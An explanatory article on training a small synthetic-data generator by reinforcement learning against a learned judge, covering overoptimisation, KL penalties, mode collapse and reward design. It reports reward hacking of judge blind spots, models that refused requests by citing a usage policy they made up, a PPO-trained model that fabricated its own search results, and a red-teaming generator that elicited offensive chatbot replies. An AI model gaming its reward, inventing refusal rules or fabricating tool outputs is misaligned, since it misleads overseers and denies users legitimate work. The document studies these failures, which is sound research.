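# Training a small model to generate synthetic data by reinforcement learning from a learned judge, and the risk that it overfits the judge

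## The generator, the judge and the model that learns from the data

Synthetic data are training examples that a program writes instead of a person. For language models they are mostly text, such as questions with answers, instructions with responses, dialogues and code. According to *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), synthetic data are useful because real data can be scarce, private or expensive, but a model trained on false or biased synthetic data may fail in the real world. The quality of the model that writes the data therefore matters a lot, and reinforcement learning is one way to improve it. The model writes examples, the examples are scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from another learned model, which also makes mistakes, so the score can rise without the data getting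 better.

### Three models and one example

Suppose a school publisher wants a model that can answer biology questions but has too few questions to train it on. The generator, a language model with 3 billion parameters (small by current standards), reads a textbook section and writes an exam question with its answer. A second model, the judge, reads each question and scores it from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator towards questions that score well, usually with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) or the related GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The generator is called the policy, and the judge's score is the reward. After this training, the generator writes perhaps 20,000 questions, and a third model, the student, trains on them.

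The judge can be a reward model, which outputs a number and has usually learned from human ratings or comparisons; a discriminator, which has learned to tell generated text from real text; or a general language model prompted to give a grade. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one term for reward models and prompted graders because both do the same job in training. The judge can also learn while the generator trains. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), it learns from reference examples, and one of the generator's tasks is to write a plausible abstract for a grant proposal from the title alone.

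Researchers have built systems similar to the exam example. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), OpenAI's model o3-mini wrote multiple-choice questions from course material and labelled each one good or bad. The prompt for later questions then included up to five good and five bad ones. This procedure changes the prompt but not the generator's weights. *KT4EQG* (2026) trains the generator, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes practice exercises, first by imitation of examples and then by reinforcement learning.

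Larger models write well without any training, but a small generator costs less to run, which matters when a dataset may need tens of thousands of examples. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) also found that size within one model family was a poor guide to the value of the data. Kim, Suk and colleagues had six models write 10,000 examples in each of nine settings, trained a student model on each set, and measured how much of the gap between the raw student and its maker's own finished version the data closed. Data from Llama-3.1-8B closed 15.9% of the gap on average, while data from its siblings with 70 and 405 billion parameters closed 14.1% and 11.3%, at 6 to 32.5 times the price. GPT-4o's data closed 29.5%, so the result doesn't prove that small models are best, and these are models from 2024.

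Privacy is another reason. A hospital whose records may not leave the premises cannot send them to an outside provider, but it can run a 3-billion-parameter model on its own machines. A general model also tends to write generic questions in a narrow domain. *ExpertGenQA* (Shahgir, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which works with US railway safety rules, gives the example of a lawyer who needs questions that combine statutes and precedents and gets "What is a subpoena?" Small models can at least do the basic task. *Generate-Then-Validate* (Wei, Stamper and Carvalho, 2025) has one write many candidate questions and filters them with the model's own probability estimates. Most of the seven human experts and the language model that reviewed the remaining questions agreed that the questions had clear answers.

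The generator needs a learned judge because a program can run code or compare a sum with the answer key, but it can't check whether an exam question is clear, suitably hard and about something worth knowing. People can, but reinforcement learning needs scores for many thousands of outputs. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes this problem for questions that a critical reader might ask about a research paper. Having people grade all 15,500 questions on three criteria would have been expensive and prone to fatigue, and leading commercial language models predicted the human grades poorly. The project therefore trained its own reward model on a set of human annotations and used it to supply the reward.

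### Judge score, true quality and downstream utility

Three quantities matter here. The judge score is the score the judge gives an output, and it is the only one of the three that training optimizes. True quality is what the judge is supposed to measure. In the example, experienced teachers could estimate it by grading a sample of questions without seeing the judge's scores. Downstream utility is how well a student model performs after training on the data, e.g. its result on a real biology exam. The publisher cares about downstream utility, and hopes that the judge score tracks true quality and that true quality tracks utility.

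The numbers below are invented. They follow the generator through one training run, with a fresh student trained at each checkpoint.

| Training step | Judge score (1–10) | True quality: teachers' grade (1–10) | Downstream utility: student's exam result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 5.2 | 5.1 | 54% |
| 100 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 60% |
| 300 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 61% |
| 800 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 55% |

Up to step 100, the judge score, the teachers' grade and the student's result all rise. Between steps 100 and 300, the judge score gains 1.5 points and the teachers' grade only 0.3. After that, the judge score climbs to 9.1, while the teachers' grade falls nearly to where it started and the student's result falls too. Someone who looked only at the judge score would choose the checkpoint at step 800.

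Suppose the judge learned from questions graded by teachers, and in this sample the questions that opened with a short clinical story were also the careful ones. The judge therefore learned to give higher scores to any question with such an opening. These questions are a blind spot, meaning a kind of output that the judge scores higher than its true quality warrants. At the start, one question in twenty has a story. Those questions score well, so training makes them more common, and by step 800 every question has a long story and asks for some trivial detail in it. We call it exploitation when the judge score rises through a blind spot instead of through better outputs. The wider literature calls this reward hacking, but as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, that term also covers quite different mechanisms, such as tampering with test files or with the environment in which a program runs.

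Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the judge score still rises but true quality falls. In the table, it begins somewhere after step 300. Overfitting the judge is a broader term for any gain in judge score that an independent measure of quality does not confirm. It also covers steps 100 to 300, when quality was still rising slowly but most of the gain in judge score did not reflect better quality.

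Blind spots of this sort are easy to find in real judges. Shahgir and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase synthetic questions about railway rules to sound more human, without changing their content. A 70-billion-parameter reward model then scored the questions much higher than before, and above those written by railway experts. Another reward model and GPT-4o as judge showed the same bias. Reward models are generally trained to rate answers, not questions, so the test used them outside their training, but so would anyone who used an off-the-shelf reward model to train a question generator.

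*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) argues from experiments on models that solve mathematics problems that training can reinforce a flaw only if the model already produces it occasionally and the judge rewards it when it appears. So if the generator never opened a question with a story, the judge's bias toward such openings would do no harm.

True quality and downstream utility can also differ, even with a perfect judge. A judge usually scores one question at a time, and 20,000 excellent questions about the same page would teach a student very little. In the railway study, one method produced 8,030 questions that covered 63% of the topics in the documents, and a search model trained on them found the right passage at the first attempt for 27.6% of expert questions. Another method produced only 3,658 questions, but they covered 73% of the topics, and a search model trained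 on them found the right passage at the first attempt for 31.1%. Kim and colleagues tried to predict the student's improvement from measurable properties of the data, including the scores of two language-model judges and a reward model, the difficulty of the instructions and their diversity. Their best regression explained about a third of the variance in improvement (R² = 0.325).

The closest match to the exam example is *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote one question for each section of a college textbook, another model answered it, and a simulated learner then took the end-of-chapter exam with only these questions and answers to study from. (The learner read them in its prompt, whereas a student model would be trained on them.) A question's utility was its contribution to the exam result. A language model also rated each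 question from 1 to 5 for salience, or how much it matters for understanding the text, which a publisher might ask a judge to rate. Salience and utility were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.097. In the chemistry chapters, for example, a request for the twelve principles of green chemistry scored low on salience but helped on the exam, while a sensible question about what happens to an atom's charge when it gains or loses electrons scored high but did not help. When human participants took the learner's place, their ratings of usefulness correlated at 0.32 with simulated utility and not at all with salience.

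Using utility as the reward would remove the need for a judge, but measuring utility directly requires repeatedly training and testing a student model. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this repeated training. It uses gradients to calculate how much each synthetic example changes a chosen measurement of the target model, and rewards the generator with that number. The control is precise enough that training on the generated text alone embedded a QR code in the target model's output weights. However, the measurement has to be differentiable, and most projects still use a judge.

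### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

Goodhart's law covers all of these cases: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) start from this law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and note that ordinary overfitting is a special case of it. In ordinary overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite set of training examples, and the goal is good performance on new ones. The model memorises the training examples, and testing it on similar held-out examples reveals the overfitting.

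Testing the generator on new material does not detect overfitting to the judge. If the generator from step 800 is given a textbook it was not trained on, it will write clinical stories about that book too, and the judge will score them at 9. The fault is in the scoring, so new material makes no difference as long as the judge stays the same.

Gao and colleagues separate two ways in which the score can run ahead of quality. The milder one needs only noise. Let the judge score be true quality *Q* plus an independent error *Z*, both normally distributed. An output that scores *s* points above the average is then better than average by

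*s* × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*Z*))

in expectation. If the error varies as much as the quality does, half of every point gained is real. This would account for a table that stopped at step 300. It cannot account for step 800, because under these assumptions more score always means more quality, only at a discount.

Quality falls only when the generator's outputs move away from the kind the judge was trained on, and Gao and colleagues expect that this shift is the main cause of the falls they measured. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores higher, which leads the generator to outputs unlike any on which the judge was corrected. In their example, longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, so the judge may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the generator will go on lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. The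 same thing happens with the clinical stories. The judge may have agreed closely with the teachers on a test set before the generator's training began, but that test set contained questions of a sort that the generator has since stopped writing.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which of a judge's errors spread in this way. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs with different graders. When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model mostly memorised that answer for that one question. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the model they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions only 3 points more often. Errors about a whole kind of question carried over almost completely to new questions, and so did preferences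 about form. Models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. (Yue and Vance use "blind spot" for correct answers that a judge wrongly rejects, the reverse of the sense above.) Because a data generator must write about new material, a blind spot should be thought of as a kind of output rather than a single misjudged question.

### Where the evidence comes from

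Few experiments have trained a data generator by reinforcement learning against a learned judge and then checked the result independently. *IntelliAsk* is among the closest. Most of what researchers know about overfitting a judge comes from experiments on models that write answers. Gao and colleagues trained theirs with PPO, and the 2026 studies mostly use GRPO. The pattern in the invented table also appears in these experiments. Liu and colleagues report that when the training judge scored answers without first reasoning about them, its scores kept rising while a stronger judge's scores began to fall. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), small models were trained on school mathematics with a judge that could not see the correct answers. The judge accepted more and more solutions while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

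It is uncertain how far this transfers to generators. A generator chooses what to ask as well as how to answer, which probably gives it more ways to exploit whatever the judge overrates. Its output is also harder to check than answers to school mathematics problems, because a set of exam questions has no answer key. Its true quality has to be assessed by teachers or by a stronger model that stays out of training. Researchers call such a model a gold judge when it also labels the data on which the training judge learns. Even a gold judge only approximates true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold labels may miss what people want, and some of Liu and colleagues' models earned high scores from the gold judge by refusing the user's request, citing a usage policy they had made up, and adding a note that the refusal was appropriate.

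## The training loop, step by step

PPO trains the generator in cycles. In each cycle it raises the probability of examples that scored above a forecast and lowers the probability of the rest. The running example here is *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a data generator this way. The generator, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to write news articles, medical abstracts, chat logs and meeting transcripts that resemble private documents, without receiving those documents as input. Training ran for 100 or 200 cycles, depending on the kind of text, and 200 cycles took about 40 GPU-hours.

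### One cycle of PPO

Many projects give the generator a supervised warm start before the first cycle, training it to imitate good examples so that its first outputs at least have the right form. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, needed a warm start when they trained small models on school mathematics, but not on competition problems. Xu and colleagues skipped it because their model could already follow instructions. A frozen copy of the generator, taken before the first cycle, serves as the reference model.

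Each cycle then begins with a batch of prompts. The prompts have to vary because only they and random sampling make the outputs differ. For the news articles, Xu and colleagues had a language model list categories of BBC news, write 500 keywords for a category and add four related keywords to each keyword. Each prompt contained one of these sets of five keywords, and the target length varied at random between 100 and 900 words. The school publisher from the earlier example could vary the textbook section, the type of question and the difficulty.

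The generator wrote two outputs for each of 64 prompts, so a batch held 128 texts. Two learned models then scored them. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, measured each output's average similarity to the private documents. GPT-4o rated how well each output followed its prompt on a scale from 1 to 10, and a rating below 6 set the reward to zero.

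To see what PPO does with a score, take one exam question with a judge score of 1.4. (The publisher would first shrink the 1-to-10 grades to a scale on which most outputs lie around 1.) PPO doesn't use this score directly. It first subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

reward = *s*(*y*) − *β* × log( *p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*) )

Here *s*(*y*) is the judge score of the text *y*, *p*(*y*) is the text's probability under the current generator, *p*₀(*y*) is its probability under the reference model, and *β* is the penalty weight. The logarithm is a sum over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. Suppose it comes to 6 nats, so the generator is now about 400 times as likely as the reference model to write this question. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. The average log-ratio over the generator's own outputs is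 the KL divergence from the reference model, so the term is usually called the KL penalty. It may not prevent overoptimisation, since a larger penalty did not stop reward hacking in preliminary runs by Xu and colleagues.

A reward of 1.1 means little until we know what the generator usually earns on such a prompt. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to forecast the reward. If its forecast is 0.8, the question has an advantage of 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, and training should make it more likely. With a forecast of 1.3 the same question would have a negative advantage and training would make it less likely. (Real implementations do this for every token. The penalty accrues token by token, the judge score arrives with the last token, and the value model updates its forecast along the way. The example treats the whole question as one decision.)

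The last step is the update. PPO usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and as it does so, the probability of each text moves away from what it was when the generator wrote it. Let *ρ* be the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and *A* the advantage. PPO maximises

min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A* )

where clip holds the ratio between its two limits and *ε* is typically 0.2. If the question has become 1.3 times as likely, the unclipped product is 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.39 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The objective takes the smaller value, 0.36. Since this value stays the same however far the ratio climbs above 1.2, the question no longer pushes the generator in that direction for the rest of the cycle. For a bad output the minimum works the other way. With an advantage of −0.3 and a ratio of 1.3, it selects −0.39, so the pressure to undo the mistake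 remains.

Only the KL penalty measures the generator's total distance from the reference model. The clip compares the generator with its state at the start of the current cycle, and this starting point resets every cycle. If a text became 20% more likely in each of 100 cycles, its probability would grow by a factor of about 80 million without the clip ever taking effect.

### The distribution that training aims for

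For any one prompt, the whole procedure tries to maximise

E[*s*(*y*)] − *β* × KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

which is the average judge score minus the weighted KL divergence. If we ignore the limits of the network and of the optimiser, the best possible generator has an exact formula:

*p*ₒₚₜ(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp( *s*(*y*) / *β* ) / *C*

The constant *C* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity behind this result, and the proof takes only a few lines. Solve the formula for the score, which gives *s*(*y*) = *β* log(*p*ₒₚₜ(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + *β* log *C*, and put this into the objective. The terms with *p*₀ cancel, and the objective becomes

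*β* log *C* − *β* × KL(*p* ‖ *p*ₒₚₜ)

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when *p* = *p*ₒₚₜ, so the objective is highest there.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore reweights what the reference model already writes by a factor that grows exponentially with the judge score. Only the ratio of the score to the penalty coefficient matters, so doubling all the judge's scores has the same effect as halving the coefficient.

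### Why a varied dataset can collapse

This optimum is often acceptable for a chatbot, since a user needs one good answer. A data generator has to produce a varied set, but the objective doesn't reward a question for being different from the other 19,999.

Suppose a prompt lets the generator choose between two topics, and the reference model picks each half the time. The judge scores questions on the first topic at 1.0 and on the second at 0.8. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of the first topic by exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55, so the generator ends up picking it about 98% of the time.

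| Penalty weight | Share of topic scored 1.0 | Share of topic scored 0.8 | Questions on the second topic in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 8,026 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 5,379 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 2,384 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 360 |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 1 |

The second topic nearly disappears although the judge scores it only 0.2 lower, and that difference may itself be a small bias in the judge. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Moving from an even split to 98% and 2% adds 0.6 nats of KL divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.03 at a weight of 0.05, while the average judge score rises by almost 0.1. The log-ratio for the exam question above was ten times as large as this divergence, so a generator can lose a topic and still appear close to its reference model.

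The reference model's tendencies also carry over. If it writes multiple-choice questions 19 times as often as open ones and the judge scores both formats equally, the optimum keeps that ratio. At a weight of 0.05, open questions would have to score about 0.15 higher to become equally common. *SAGE* (2026) describes how training models to solve problems with checkable answers sharpens the common modes and suppresses rare outputs, because training multiplies the reference distribution.

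Researchers disagree on whether the KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the generator can't collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be too small to help the student, as with a topic that appears once in 20,000 questions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that with a low penalty weight, as in many real runs, the optimum itself concentrates on a narrow set of outputs, so even a perfect optimiser would collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising the average reward, which the penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability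 of the outcome, which makes the frequency of each outcome proportional to its reward. With this change and no KL penalty, the two topics would settle at 56% and 44%.

Actual training may lose more variety than the formula predicts. Suppose the judge scores both topics equally, so that the optimum is an even split. A generator that writes about only one topic falls short of the best objective by *β* × log 2, which is 0.035 points at a weight of 0.05. This follows from the direction of the KL divergence, which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only requires the model to put its probability somewhere in a high-reward region, not to cover every such region. A small network may also be unable to represent the varied optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out this case for pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose the network can reach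 either a varied generator whose questions pass 95% of the time or a narrow one whose questions pass 99% of the time but that is 10 nats further from the reference model. The narrow generator has the higher objective at any penalty weight below 0.004.

All these formulas apply to each prompt separately, which is why varied prompts help so much. If the prompt fixes the topic, the generator can't switch to one with a higher reward without ignoring the prompt, and in Xu and colleagues' set-up an output that ignored its prompt got no reward. Collapse can then affect only what the prompt leaves open, such as the question's format or opening.

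Narrow data does seem to harm student models, as in the railway study. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers from a single model, from several models or from people. Both sizes predicted held-out human text less well after training on one model's answers than on several models' answers, and their own outputs were more predictable. These results measure breadth rather than skill. Still, a project that generates its whole dataset with one trained generator has a single source from the start, before any collapse.

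### Collapse in trained generators

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) described an early case in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They trained a generator to write questions that provoke offensive replies from a chatbot, with a classifier's score of the reply as the reward. The algorithm was A2C, an older method that also uses a value model but has no clipped ratio. They added a KL penalty to keep the generator from settling on a single successful question, and tried three strengths. Before training, 3.7% of questions drew an offensive reply. With the weakest penalty, over 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Such a set is still useful for finding a chatbot's faults, since even one successful question helps, but it would have been close to worthless as training data. With the strongest penalty,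 the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries.

The results of Xu and colleagues, who used PPO, contain a milder sign of the same thing. They compared their generator with Aug-PE, which repeatedly prompts an untrained model and selects the outputs closest to the private documents. In the runs without privacy noise, the trained generator's texts were on average more similar to the private documents than Aug-PE's on three of four datasets, but their overall distribution was farther from that of the private documents on all four. Xu and colleagues attribute some of this gap to Aug-PE selecting outputs to reduce that distance, but they also note that its outputs may be more diverse. The loss can't have been severe, because GPT-2 students still learned more from the trained generator's data on every dataset.

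Some generators get a reward that depends on the rest of the batch. One is R-Zero, described in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), which trains one model to write mathematics problems and another to solve them, without a judge of quality. A problem earns the most when the solver's repeated answers split evenly. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives the formula as 1 − 2|*v* − ½|, where *v* is the share of answers that agree with the majority. The algorithm then subtracts a repetition penalty. It groups problems with similar wording, and the penalty for each problem is the size of its group divided by the size of the batch, so 32 near-duplicates in a batch of 128 would each lose 0.25. If the same rule treated each of the two topics in the example above as a group, their shares would settle close to 60% and 40%, where both earn 0.4 after the penalty.

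*R-Diverse* (2026) argues that such a penalty produces only an illusion of diversity. The penalty covers a single batch, so the generator can return to the same high-reward problems in the next round. It also compares only wording. A problem about trains and one about water tanks can share no phrases yet require the same pair of equations, so the student practises one skill twice. A publisher could fix the first weakness by comparing new questions with a store of old ones. The second is harder to fix because someone or something has to judge which skill a question requires.

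Some of the loss of variety can happen outside reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed models that write answers through several stages of post-training. Among 16 answers to the same prompt, the effective number of different ones fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models, and to 1.3 on school mathematics. Two lines of models with the same sequence of stages lost diversity at different stages, and in one of them much of the loss came from imitating only two teacher models. A warm start on one teacher's questions could reduce a data generator's variety in the same way. The reference model would then be narrow too, and the KL penalty would keep the generator close to it.

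### GRPO

GRPO removes the value model. For each prompt the generator writes a group of outputs, and the group itself supplies the forecast. The advantage of output *i* is

*Aᵢ* = ( *sᵢ* − group mean ) / group standard deviation

Suppose four questions for the same prompt score 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The clipped update then works as in PPO. The KL penalty usually moves from the reward to the objective, often in a form called k3. For each token, k3 is *u* − 1 − log *u*, where *u* = *p*₀/*p*. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that k3 has the same average as the plain log-ratio when the current generator wrote the samples, and that many training frameworks use it because it is never negative.

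Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise in a learned judge's scores. If the four scores were 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07, the advantages would be the same as before. Differences of 0.01, which may be only noise, would then move the generator as much as differences of 0.2. This matters less with pass-or-fail rewards, because a group in which every output passes has no differences to magnify.

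Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 uses GRPO because it avoids storing and training a second network, which is often as large as the generator. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made this style of training popular in early 2025, was also trained with it. However, GRPO needs more samples per prompt. Shen and colleagues used groups of seven or eight, found that GRPO took more compute for that reason, and got comparable results from the two algorithms. For a data generator, larger groups also mean that a batch of the same size covers fewer prompts. A batch of 128 outputs covers 64 prompts with two outputs each, as in Xu and colleagues' PPO runs, but only 16 prompts with eight outputs each.

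*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a failure of PPO. The paper's model, KG-R1, has 3 billion parameters and answers questions by querying a database of facts over several turns. When trained with GRPO, it answered 82.8% of questions correctly on one benchmark and 65.3% on a harder one. When trained with PPO, it answered 59.6% and 35.7% correctly and started to make up its search results. Asked who directed *Inception*, it sent a query and then wrote the database's reply itself, listing Christopher Nolan together with Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. The paper concludes that GRPO is more stable for this task.

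The comparison between PPO and GRPO is weaker than it looks because, according to the paper's appendix, the PPO run also switched off the per-turn rewards for well-formed queries that return real results. Under GRPO, removing those rewards alone lowered accuracy to 69.3% and 52.0%, so their absence might account for about 13 of the 23 points lost on the first benchmark and 13 of the 30 on the second. The PPO run also used default settings. The paper attributes the failure to the value model, which it says could not distinguish invented results from real ones, but a value model only predicts the reward, which fixed rules computed. One of those rules gave a reward whenever a correct answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved information. If that rule counted text the model had written itself, listing many names was a good way to earn the reward under either algorithm. KG-R1 is also a question-answering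 model trained without a learned judge, so its results give little reason to avoid PPO for a data generator.

### What a small generator changes

Small generators often start out weak, which makes the penalty weight harder to choose. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studied this in models that learn to find paths through a graph. Without a KL penalty, the models' outputs kept getting less diverse during training. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. The analysis suggests that the penalty helps when the starting model is already capable but can hinder learning when it is weak, because it penalizes every move away from the model's own poor outputs. A publisher with a weak 3-billion-parameter generator would want a low penalty weight for quality and a high one for variety.

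Good samples may also be rare. If 2% of the generator's questions are good, a group of eight contains at least one good question only 15% of the time. Otherwise, GRPO ranks bad questions against each other, and the judge's preferences among those are probably not worth learning. A PPO batch of 128 outputs would contain two or three good ones. A better warm start helps with both algorithms, and the generator can produce the training data for it. Perez and colleagues sampled half a million questions from their untrained generator, kept the 18,444 that worked and fine-tuned on 90% of those. They made only one pass through the data to preserve variety, but the resulting questions were still less diverse than those they got by putting successful examples in the prompt.

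The judge can require more computation than the generator. Perez and colleagues used a 280-billion-parameter generator and a 1.4-billion-parameter judge, but Xu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter generator and sent its outputs to GPT-4o. At 128 outputs per cycle, 200 cycles require 25,600 ratings, on top of the 40 GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues reduce the judge's computation by asking it a yes-or-no question and reading the probabilities of the two answers in a single pass, instead of having it write a response. The reward is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", set to zero below a threshold. This shortcut may make the judge easier to exploit, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found with a judge that graded without reasoning first.

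## Choosing what the judge rewards

Reinforcement learning trains the generator to increase its reward, so the choice of reward determines what it learns. The school publisher could train a reward model on teachers' preferences, train a discriminator on real exam questions, measure how closely each new question resembles the real ones, or have a large language model grade each question against a rubric. These methods all score the question itself. Scoring the question's effect on the student model would be closer to what the publisher wants, but would take much more computation.

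### A reward model trained on preferences

A reward model usually learns from pairs. A teacher reads two questions about the same textbook section and picks the better one, and the model learns to score that one higher. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that question *a* wins against question *b*:

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*))))

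The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's choice:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

If the model scores the first question at 1.4 and the second at 0.4, it gives the first a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the teacher chose the first question and 1.31 if the teacher chose the second. In the second case, the correction to the scores is 2.7 times as strong, because the gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome (0.73 instead of 0.27).

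The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same textbook section. Adding 100 to every score for one section would leave it unchanged, so a question on photosynthesis and one on genetics that both score 1.4 may not be equally good. This does little harm in training, since PPO's value model and GRPO's group mean both subtract such an offset. It matters more if the publisher later discards every question below a fixed score.

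The difference between two questions' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. If 80% of teachers prefer a question that tests understanding to one that tests recall, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 99% prefer a question without a typo to the same question with one, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.99/0.01), or 4.60. Fixing a typo would then raise the score over three times as much as testing understanding instead of recall, although the typo would hardly affect a student model.

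Most of the effort goes into the comparisons. At one minute each, 10,000 of them take teachers about 167 hours. After that, scoring a question takes a single pass through the model. Off-the-shelf reward models avoid the labelling, but they were trained to score answers to requests. Shahgir and colleagues worked around this by presenting the source passage and a request for a question as the user's message, and the generated question as the assistant's answer.

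### A discriminator or a measure of similarity

If the publisher has a few thousand real exam questions but no ratings, it can train a discriminator to tell them from the generator's. With equal numbers of real and generated questions, the best possible discriminator gives a question *y* the probability

*D*(*y*) = *p*ᵣₑₐₗ(*y*) / (*p*ᵣₑₐₗ(*y*) + *p*(*y*))

of being real, where *p*ᵣₑₐₗ is the distribution of real questions and *p* that of the generator. Suppose 5% of real questions open with a clinical story but 30% of generated ones do. A discriminator that looked only at the opening would give a story question a probability of 0.05/0.35, or 14%, and the generator would learn to write fewer of them. This is a useful property for a data generator, because a discriminator lowers the reward of anything the generator writes too often. But the discriminator has to keep learning as the generator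 changes. If the publisher froze it at this point, it would go on penalising clinical stories until none were left.

A discriminator takes little compute to run, since a small classifier is often enough, but it rewards every feature of the real questions, including irrelevant ones. If the real questions came from scanned exam papers, the generator could raise its reward by adding scanning errors. The discriminator can also reward a question with a wrong answer key, because such a question can still look real.

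Similarity to real texts is simpler still. The reward is the new question's average embedding similarity to the real ones, as in part of Xu and colleagues' reward. It requires no labels and no training of a judge, but the average has an awkward maximum. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine similarity between a question *x* and *N* real questions *v*₁ to *v*ₙ is

(1/*N*) × Σ *x*·*v*ⱼ = *x*·*m*

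where *m* is the mean of the real embeddings. The score is therefore highest for a question that points in the direction of the mean. Suppose half the real questions are about genetics, with embedding (1, 0), and half about ecology, with embedding (0, 1). A genetics question scores 0.5 and so does an ecology question, but a vague question halfway between them, with embedding (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71. The reward prefers the vague question to every real one. This may be one reason why Xu and colleagues' texts were individually closer to the private documents but collectively farther from them. Using the similarity to the nearest real question would remove this problem, but would give the highest score to a copy.

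Closeness to real data in an embedding space also seems to be a poor sign of usefulness. *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic training sets with the questions used to test the student and found that this closeness often failed to predict the student's gains.

Thrush and colleagues tested both kinds of reward in training. They wanted a generator whose text would make a language model better at predicting Spanish stories, but gave it only English Wikipedia articles and a request to paraphrase them. One baseline rewarded each paraphrase for its average embedding similarity to the Spanish stories, and another for the probability of Spanish assigned by a fixed language classifier, which worked like a frozen discriminator. The generator did not reliably learn to write Spanish with either baseline. In the few cases where it did write Spanish, it soon collapsed to repeating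 a handful of words.

### A language model with a rubric

A rubric is the easiest reward to set up. The publisher writes down what a good question is, and a language model reads each question and returns a grade. Kim and colleagues used this format to measure data quality. The grader wrote detailed feedback, then gave a whole-number grade from 1 to 5, with each grade defined by a short description. For code, a 3 meant mostly correct with minor logic issues or inefficiencies, and a 5 meant fully correct and optimally efficient. Changing the reward only requires editing the prompt, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons.

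The running cost is higher because every grade requires a response from a large model. Whole-number grades are also coarse. If GRPO samples eight questions for a prompt and all of them get a 4, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal for training the generator. Scoring several criteria separately and averaging the scores gives finer differences, but someone has to choose the weights.

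People writing a rubric may also leave out important criteria because they don't know what makes a question useful. In the textbook experiment described earlier, salience would have been a natural criterion, yet it was almost unrelated to a question's effect on exam results. Even requirements meant only to make grading easier can make the data less useful. For example, a publisher might ask for questions in JSON, a structured format that lets a program separate the question from its answer. When Kim and colleagues asked generators for JSON instead of free text, the resulting data closed 4.45 percentage points less of the student's performance gap on average.

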